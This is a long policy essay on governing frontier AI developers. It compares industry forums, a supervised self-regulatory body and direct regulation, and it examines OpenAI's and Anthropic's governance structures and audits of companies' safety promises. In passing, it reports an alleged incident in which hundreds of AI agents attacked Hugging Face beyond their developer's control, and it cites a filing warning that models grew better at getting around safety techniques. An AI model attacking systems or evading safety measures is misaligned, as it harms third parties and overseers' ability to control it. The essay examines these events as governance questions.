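Suppose a developer has agreed to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It learns that a rival is about to release a better model, so it releases its own with the test half finished, and only a few employees know.

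The FMF could only recommend such a test. The developer's published report might mention the test without giving the results, and the omission would look like ordinary caution about dangerous information. If another member noticed, that member's director could raise the matter with the board, where the developer also has a seat. The forum might then write clearer guidance.

If SAFA had no supervisor, the developer's auditor might find the gap in the records a few months later. The auditor would report it to a committee of the developer's board, and SAFA would see the report only if its contract with the developer required it. SAFA could then withdraw a certificate or announce the breach, and perhaps impose a fine if the contract allowed one. The developer could argue that the rule didn't apply to this version of the model, or it could resign from SAFA. The developer might also be paying a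 good part of SAFA's staff salaries, as one of its three founders.

In the kind of supervised SRO Thomas describes, the model would have to pass the test before release. Examiners could demand the records, and the licensed safety officer would have good reason to refuse to sign. If the developer released the model anyway, the SRO would first try to agree on a remedy with the developer, such as withdrawing the model until the test was complete. A dispute would go to a hearing, then to the SRO's board, the supervisor and finally a federal court. The supervisor could also act against the developer directly.

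| | FMF | SAFA without a supervisor | Supervised SRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have to run the test? | No | Only if its contract says so | Yes, by law |
| Who is likely to find out? | Employees or outside researchers | The developer's own auditor | The SRO's examiners |
| Worst likely penalty | Expulsion | Whatever the contract allows | A large fine and suspension of the model |
| Can the developer escape by resigning? | Yes | Probably | Not while it builds frontier models |
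| Where can it appeal? | No published route | Wherever the contract allows | The SRO's board, the supervisor, then a court |

A supervisor that acts quickly can deter rushing with a much smaller fine. In the earlier example of two competing companies, rushing gained a developer $3 billion if its rival was careful, so the fine had to be about $3.3 billion if inspectors caught nine breaches in ten. Suppose the developer earns that $3 billion evenly over 100 days, and the supervisor suspends the model after ten days whenever inspectors catch a breach. A developer that is caught then keeps only $300 million. On average, rushing gains it $570 million before any fine, so a fine of about $630 million is enough to deter it.

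FINRA's hearings and appeals can take years. An AI body that copied this process but could not suspend models would usually decide long after the 100 days were over. Even a quick suspension would do little about an open-weight model, since people would already have copies.

### Objections to a supervised SRO

The most common objection is capture, in which a rule-maker comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. This can happen without bribery. An examiner may hope for a job at one of the companies, or may come to share the companies' views after years of hearing their side of every argument. Members also know far more than their supervisor about how their models work, so they can often argue convincingly that a strict rule is impractical.

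Thomas replies that developers will want the SRO to examine their rivals. Each rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one company usually gains from strict enforcement. This is plausible when the burden is uneven, but a rule that delays every release by three months hurts all the members, and they could easily agree to weaken it. For such rules, his other protections matter more, particularly a majority of independent governors and a supervisor who can write a rule or bring a case if the SRO won't.

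The supervisor's officials might also use their power over the SRO to punish a company that had annoyed the president or protect one that had pleased him. To limit this, Thomas would let the supervisor edit rules only on subjects listed in the law and require it to give reasons that a court could review.

The Constitution restricts how much power Congress can give a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, fix working hours for the whole industry. Four years later the Court upheld a different scheme for coal, in which producers proposed prices and a government commission had the final say. A body like FINRA is generally lawful because the SEC likewise has the final say.

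Horse racing shows how hard it can be to give an SRO enough government oversight to satisfy the courts. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the law behind the sport's SRO because the FTC, which supervises the SRO, couldn't change its rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the SRO's rule-making powers but objected to its enforcement powers, which other appeals courts had upheld. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the New Orleans court to reconsider.

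FINRA has faced the same problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that it probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body would therefore be legally safer if government officials approved its most drastic penalties before they took effect. Suspensions could still be quick, as long as the supervisor, not the SRO, issued the order.

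SAFA avoids these problems because companies are free to make promises to each other by contract. The problems would arise if Congress ordered every developer to follow whatever standards SAFA later wrote.

A different objection is that brokerage is a poor model for AI. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and expelling one would barely affect the market. Suspending one of about five frontier developers could cut off millions of customers, including hospitals and government offices, so a supervisor might hesitate to do it. FINRA's rules also deal largely with familiar misconduct, such as unsuitable advice and missing records, and customers can usually calculate their losses. An AI body would try to prevent disasters that have never happened, so it would have few past cases to show whether a test was too strict or too lenient.

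The small number of firms also has advantages. A body with five members could keep a permanent team of examiners inside each one, which FINRA could never afford to do. The lack of past cases would be as much of a problem for a government agency as for an SRO. But it is a good reason to change the rules often, and FINRA's procedure for doing so, which can take up to 240 days, would be slow for models that change every few months.

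FINRA's history also counts against starting with SAFA alone. Congress created the SEC in 1934, four years before it passed the law that allowed brokers' associations to regulate their members under the SEC's supervision. Brokers knew that the government could write the rules if they didn't. If SAFA starts without a supervisor, its members will be used to working without one by the time Congress proposes one, and they will be in a better position to resist.

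SAFA's independence would depend heavily on the people who run it. 李 lists several candidates the working group discussed for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser, though the group had not yet approached all of them. They include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who worked on technology policy for President Biden; and Sriram Krishnan, who did so for President Trump. A well-known chief executive could embarrass the founders by resigning, but would also need a fixed term and a budget the founders couldn't cut during a dispute in order to resist them in everyday decisions.

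Few experts have no ties to the field, as the candidates for scientific adviser show. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI. Beth Barnes runs METR. Both know a great deal about testing models, but Christiano would be advising on standards for OpenAI's products. If Barnes took the post and stayed at METR, SAFA might have to decide whether to accredit her organization as an auditor. SAFA could still use such people as advisers and have others make the decisions in which they have an interest.

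### Direct regulation

Congress could also skip the private body and give an agency the power to write and enforce the rules. Thomas concedes that, in theory, such an agency could have every advantage of an SRO, including fees from the industry and freedom from the civil service pay scale, but he doubts that Congress would ever let it pay engineers $1 million a year. He is probably right about the salary, but Congress already lets the SEC and the Federal Reserve pay more than most agencies, and some experts would accept less than the companies offer in order to work on public safety.

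The European Union regulates AI developers directly. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can respond to the Commission's findings before it is fined and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

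For a developer with revenue of $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. In the two-company example, a company gains $3 billion by rushing while its rival is careful, so the fine alone wouldn't deter it even if the Commission caught every breach. The power to take a model off the market would be a stronger deterrent.

The EU's rules also cover more kinds of harm than US bills do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compared the two. The US bills define a catastrophe by high thresholds, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. The EU's broader scope gives officials more to investigate with the same staff.

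California's frontier AI law gives voluntary promises legal force without requiring anyone to agree on a common standard first. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer doesn't follow its own. But a company can avoid penalties by promising less, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in as revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

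The federal government has mostly acted case by case. Its export controls quickly took Anthropic's models out of use, but Anthropic had no published rule to follow beforehand. The administration has also kept its voluntary framework for reviewing new models private, as Fortune reported in August, so outsiders can't judge whether officials treat companies equally. Thomas considers such improvisation the real alternative to an SRO, at least for now. His view gets some support from Congress, where, Duball reported, House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier House report on AI obsolete and a consensus "elusive".

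People can also sue AI companies. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident, and the plaintiffs allege that the company broke a state computer crime law. A judge can order a company to hand over internal documents that it would not show a trade association. But a lawsuit starts after the damage, and the victims have to find out which model caused it.

Pressure for public rules grew during the fall, and some of it came from the industry. Stan reported that 21 countries and the EU called on September 22 for international oversight of frontier AI, and that Bill Gates had said self-regulation was not enough. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft helped found the FMF and has a seat on its board, so it knows what a voluntary forum can do. It also has a commercial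 interest, because a rule that covers only the most advanced models might apply mainly to its competitors.

Microsoft wants to keep companies' internal tests and independent assessments, and add government tests for the most serious risks. It wants officials to build on industry's existing standards while keeping authority over what the law requires. The FMF or SAFA could then keep drafting tests, and a developer that skipped one would have to answer to the government.

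## Company structures meant to protect a public purpose

Without such a law, a developer that skips a test answers mainly to its own board. Four of the FMF's six members, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, are ordinary business corporations. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. A charitable foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic choose some or all of each company's directors.

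### What directors of an ordinary company owe

Most large companies in the United States incorporate in Delaware, so its courts have shaped corporate law across the country. Directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders instead of for themselves. The basic duties are similar in Washington State, where Microsoft incorporated.

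In Delaware, directors' loyalty to the company means increasing its value for its shareholders. Craigslist, the classified-ads company, adopted a measure to keep eBay, a minority shareholder, from buying more shares. Its directors said they wanted to protect the company's community-minded culture. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck the measure down because the directors had not shown that it served shareholders' financial interests.

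Directors still have wide discretion to spend money on safety. Under the business judgment rule, courts won't second-guess a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and acted in good faith, and the decision had some rational business purpose. If Alphabet's board delayed a model for three months because a disaster would damage the company, a shareholder's lawsuit would almost certainly fail, even if the delay cost billions. So a forum member can rarely justify opposing a safety rule by citing corporate law.

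Delaware law requires directors to pay some attention to safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021 another Delaware court let a similar case go ahead against Boeing's directors over two crashes that killed 346 people, and their insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. A frontier developer's board that never discussed dangerous capabilities could face the same kind of claim. But a board that receives a worrying report, discusses it and lawfully releases the model anyway has probably met this duty.

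The duty also covers only the company's own value. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors should consider the harm Meta does to the rest of the economy. A Delaware court dismissed the case. Directors may consider harm to outsiders, but nobody can make them do so unless the harm could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers for the company.

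The chief executive or the board of any of the four companies could delay a release. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg runs the company, chairs the board and controls most of the votes, so nobody inside could reverse his decision. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a narrow majority of its votes. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so investors who disliked a delay could try to replace directors at the next annual meeting. Outsiders would probably notice a delay only if the company had already announced a release date, and they might never learn that a safety team had asked for a delay and been refused.

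### The public benefit corporation

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit stated in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its main IPO filing, describes the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

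Suppose delaying a model's release would cost a company $2 billion but lower the chance of an accident by five percentage points. The accident would cost the company $10 billion and outsiders $100 billion, so on average the delay would save the company $500 million and outsiders $5 billion. An ordinary board that looked only at the company's losses would release the model without delay, but a public benefit corporation's board could openly delay it for the outsiders' sake.

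It could also release the model, because the law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets. Directors meet the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and don't make a choice that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The structure protects directors who want to be careful but does little to make other directors act carefully.

The reporting duty is light too. At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and the facts and its own assessment of how well it met those objectives. It doesn't have to publish the statement or hire an outside auditor unless its charter requires this. A developer that releases a model every three months could release eight models between statements.

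Members of the public cannot sue over the balance, but shareholders can if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, about 20,600 shares met the $2 million threshold. A university endowment or a charity that cared about AI safety could afford that, although its claim would still have to overcome the lenient test for directors' decisions.

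A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, the standard Delaware rule has required only the board's approval and a majority of shareholder votes, though a company's charter can require more. xAI, which started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, had given up the status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change more than a year later.

### OpenAI after its restructuring

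OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, under the control of the original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the company's value rose steeply. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.

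The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so OpenAI needed both of them not to object. California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation of a year and a half that ended in concessions on charitable assets, on safety and on keeping OpenAI in California. These are the conditions that matter most for a delayed model:

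- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can order extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings.
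- The foundation had a year to find a second director with no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI has to tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The first condition goes well beyond Delaware's ordinary balancing duty. In the earlier example, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $2 billion. But someone has to decide whether a question is about safety. Whether to finish a test for biological weapons is plainly a safety question, but a cut in the budget for monitoring software might reach the board as a financial matter.

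On paper, the safety committee could stop a release by itself. When the conditions took effect, it had four members, and Kolter was the only one who wasn't also a director of the company. To stop a release, he therefore needed the votes of at least two people who sat on both boards. The foundation's board could presumably replace the committee's members if it disliked a decision. The attorneys general could ask for the records, but everyone else would learn of a decision only through an announcement or a leak.

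*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation was required to have a second director who does not sit on the company's board, and it met this requirement on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The review concludes that OpenAI satisfied the minimum terms but not their intent. Directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about its models than a separate board relying on management's summaries would, but they are poorly placed to judge decisions they helped to make.

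The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed a more basic problem. A committee can't stop a test when the company itself doesn't know the test has gone wrong. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The agents ran on experimental models, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed their safeguards. The power to stop a release didn't cover these models.

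Both attorneys general have since acted. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's justice department served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena a year after approving the restructuring. California sued OpenAI in November and named as a co-defendant the foundation that is supposed to keep the company safe. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says the state accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims as well as public nuisance. California relies on its unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, which it could also use against a company with no charitable parent.

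Private plaintiffs have had less success in enforcing the mission. Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

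OpenAI's earlier history shows that a board's formal powers may not be enough to make its decisions hold. In November 2023 the non-profit's board, which had full legal control, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. A board that ordered a long and expensive delay would need the support of at least a good part of the staff.

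### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, the power to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders wanted directors to have a reason to balance profit against public benefit when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company.

The trust has five seats, one of them empty in late October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the four trustees:

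- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. All four have impressive careers, but none became known for work in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This may matter less if the trustees choose directors who understand the risks and will stand up to management.

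Before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October that one of those four was empty because the trust had not replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. The vacancy left the trust without the majority it had a right to. It had chosen three of the remaining directors, and the other three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, Dario Amodei could normally have broken the tie as chief executive.

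The listing added a second center of power. Anthropic now has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Choosing and removing a majority of directors | No |
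| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' share also elects the directors the trust doesn't choose. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

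### Whether the trust could win an argument

Critics have long doubted that the trust could enforce a decision shareholders opposed. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a failsafe that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell how large that majority had to be.

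Anthropic answered part of this complaint by filing the trust agreement with its S-1. Mowshowitz reads the agreement as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. On that reading, the trust is better protected from outside investors than from insiders. Anthropic's insiders may well care more about safety than its investors do, but they also own many shares, and they are the people whose judgment the trustees most need to question when those insiders are sure their own model is safe.

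The agreement also limits who can sue to enforce it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reported that outside shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. If that group of shares were worth $1 trillion, the shareholders suing would need to hold $100 billion of it. Someone with $2 million of shares can claim that Anthropic's directors failed to balance the company's interests but can't claim that the company broke the trust agreement. The trustees, the company and the founders' company have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

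According to Sharma, the company's current safety policy normally has the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. This rule is useful because a developer in a race will find that argument tempting, but it doesn't apply when management considers a model safe without that argument.

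In that case the board could overrule the chief executive, but the trust could not. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, noted that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice, and Anthropic said in June that they do so on critical decisions. They also get advance notice of certain major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. But to force a delay, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, before the release date. Sharma pointed out that investors still need to ask how a disagreement between management, the board and the trust would end.

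### What Anthropic told investors

In its S-1, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. It also warned them that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it said some of its own people share.

Nolan (2026) highlighted two further warnings relevant to safety in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic wrote that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. It also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so it might become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

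An investor could conclude from this that Anthropic will sometimes give up profit for safety, but could not tell how much or how often. Mowshowitz thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as normal as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Securities law requires companies to describe the risks their investors face, but describing the risks to bystanders in the same detail would be voluntary.

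### What a stock-market listing changes

Investors in a listed company can usually vote out its managers. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that extra votes for Anthropic's founders were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. Unequal voting rights are common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

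Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because one group controls most of the votes. It can therefore skip the usual requirement that most directors be independent, but it must still have an independent audit committee.

Votes are only one source of pressure. When a company's share price falls, employees who own shares lose money and the company has more trouble hiring. Lenders and business partners can also write conditions into their contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A long delay could cause Anthropic to miss such a target, which would give Google financial leverage over a competitor that also sits on the FMF's board.

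The debt would also keep growing during a delay, because the Broadcom notes carry 9% interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash. On the full $42 billion, 90 days of interest would come to about $930 million. Sharma recommends that boards ask their finance chiefs to work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including its effect on customers and pay. Without that estimate, a board may discover during an emergency that it can't afford to use its powers.

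A listing helps outsiders in other respects. Anthropic must now publish its finances every quarter, so a delay that hurt sales would eventually show up in the accounts, even if the company didn't explain it. But a decision to skip a test and release on time wouldn't show up unless the model then did harm. Shareholders who sue over false statements about safety can recover only their own losses on the shares, not the losses of people the model injured.

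OpenAI may soon face the same pressures. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing, just before 42 state attorneys general began investigating how it treats its users. After a listing, the foundation would still choose the directors, who would have to put the mission first on safety. But the foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. At the October 2025 valuation, a 10% fall in the share price would have cost it about $13 billion it could otherwise have spent on charity. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, so in this respect they are freer to support an expensive delay, although they have less power to order one.

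Sharma also wants companies to name the person responsible for any decision to override a safety pause, and to record the reasons, before the release. An industry forum could make this a condition of membership for all six companies, whatever their legal form, and let an outside auditor read the records. Zuckerberg could still overrule his safety staff at Meta, but he would have to record his reasons.

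## How well companies have kept their public safety promises

Most people who check AI companies' promises can see only what the companies publish, not the internal records that would show whether a company had overruled its own safety staff. A company's score therefore depends on how much it discloses as well as how carefully it behaves.

### How to check a promise

Suppose a company promises to let outsiders test its models before release. A checher first has to define an observable criterion for keeping the promise, such as an organization with no financial tie to the company testing the finished model for at least two weeks. The checker then picks a date for the assessment, since a company that fails in March may comply by June. The last step is to look for public evidence, such as a report by the testers, and award a point if the evidence is good enough.

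This method scores a promise kept without public evidence the same as a broken one. If company A keeps 24 of 30 promises but publishes evidence for only 12, it scores 40%. If company B keeps only 15 but publishes evidence for all of them, it scores 50%. Company A may have good reason to withhold some evidence, because a detailed account of how it protects its models could help someone steal them.

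Vague promises can make a company look better than it is. Almost any developer can keep a promise to "advance safety research" by publishing one paper. They also make it hard to tell when a company has broken its word. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international pledge, while Google said it was honoring its commitments. Whether Google broke the pledge depends partly on whether an experimental version that the public can use counts as a release.

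Even a precise promise can be hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible ten months later. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to 20%. Outsiders could not measure this themselves and learned of it only from insiders.

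### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined them in September, and Apple followed a year later. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft and report publicly on what their models can do.

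Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They scored all 16 companies using only what the companies had disclosed about themselves by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They disagreed on 117, about a quarter, and vague wording caused much of the disagreement. The whole team then settled the final scores.

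The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, and Apple came last with four, or 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high to fit its other results.) Some of these companies may have scored zero because they keep their security measures secret. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making theft easier.

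The best result, 92% for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-made audio and images, is misleading. Half of the companies didn't make models that produce audio or images, and most of them got the points anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

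The scoring was sometimes generous because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The White House had created no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report, six months after making such promises, on what they had done about each one. They also wanted promises to suit each company, since a promise to protect model weights means little for a business that mostly uses other developers' models.

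### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. They promised to publish their frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise is easy to check, because a company either has or hasn't published a framework by a given date.

All 12 companies on METR's list of published safety policies are among the 20 signatories. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, covers seven of the signatories in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks by then. Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai had not, more than 15 months after the Paris summit.

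Checking whether companies follow their frameworks is harder. The index describes Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented and the other three as in progress, but Anthropic's rating comes from the company's own answer to a survey. The frameworks also rarely set numerical thresholds. If a company promises stronger safeguards once a model gives "significant" help to someone building a weapon, outsiders can't easily tell when the promise applies.

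### The latest AI Safety Index

The index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts reviewed public evidence and the survey answers that five of the companies had sent in. They graded the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute then averaged their grades:

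| Company | FMF member? | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI's grade is a C in the index's table but a C+ in its text, because the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

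Unlike Wang and colleagues' scores, these grades reflect what the experts thought a careful developer should do, whether or not the company had promised it. So OpenAI could meet 83% of the White House indicators and still get a C. For example, the experts criticized all nine companies for not running controlled experiments on whether their current flagship models help people cause harm. They also found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after its staff had used it widely for some time.

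The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. The institute is also an advocate. Two of its 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. But these two indicators are unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's ratings.

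### Whether FMF membership made the difference

Members of the Frontier Model Forum did better than other companies in all three checks:

| Check | FMF members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, average score | 74.4% (six companies) | 40.7% (ten companies) |
| Seoul signatories on METR's list | 6 of 6 | 6 of 14 |
| AI Safety Index, average score | 2.07 (four companies) | 0.64 (five companies) |

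The forum may have helped companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues noted that its technical reports are partly meant to make voluntary commitments easier to follow, and a company with a small safety team could save a lot of time by using them.

But the members would probably have scored higher even without the forum. They include some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford people to run tests and write up the results. An applicant also has to publish its guidelines for managing risk before it can join, and these checks reward that behavior. Membership itself earned companies points too, because it counted as taking part in a body that shares information about risks. But those points can explain only a little of the gap. Members met about ten more of the 30 White House indicators than other companies did, and at most two or three of those ten concern sharing information.

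Inflection AI, the only one of the seven original White House signatories that never joined the forum, scored 37%, while the other six averaged 74%. But Microsoft hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which is a more obvious reason for its poor record than not belonging to the forum.

Amazon and Meta joined the forum in May 2024, so a researcher could score their published practices before and after that date and compare the change with the change at similar companies that stayed out. New laws would still complicate the comparison. Meta's grade in the index rose from D to D+ between the winter and summer editions, long after it joined, and the institute noted that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

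### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Audits of this kind can miss a company that changes its promises so that it still meets them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

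Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. These are the main changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for safeguards | Bring the risk from Anthropic's own models down to an acceptable level, whatever rivals do | Carry out a company plan whatever rivals do, and recommend stricter measures for the whole industry |
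| If the stricter measures aren't ready | Pause | No unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic commits to staying in line with the stricter measures only when it is confident that relevant rivals are doing so |
| Future safety work | Required safeguards for each level, with the highest levels largely undefined | A published roadmap of goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | No regular report on overall risk | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

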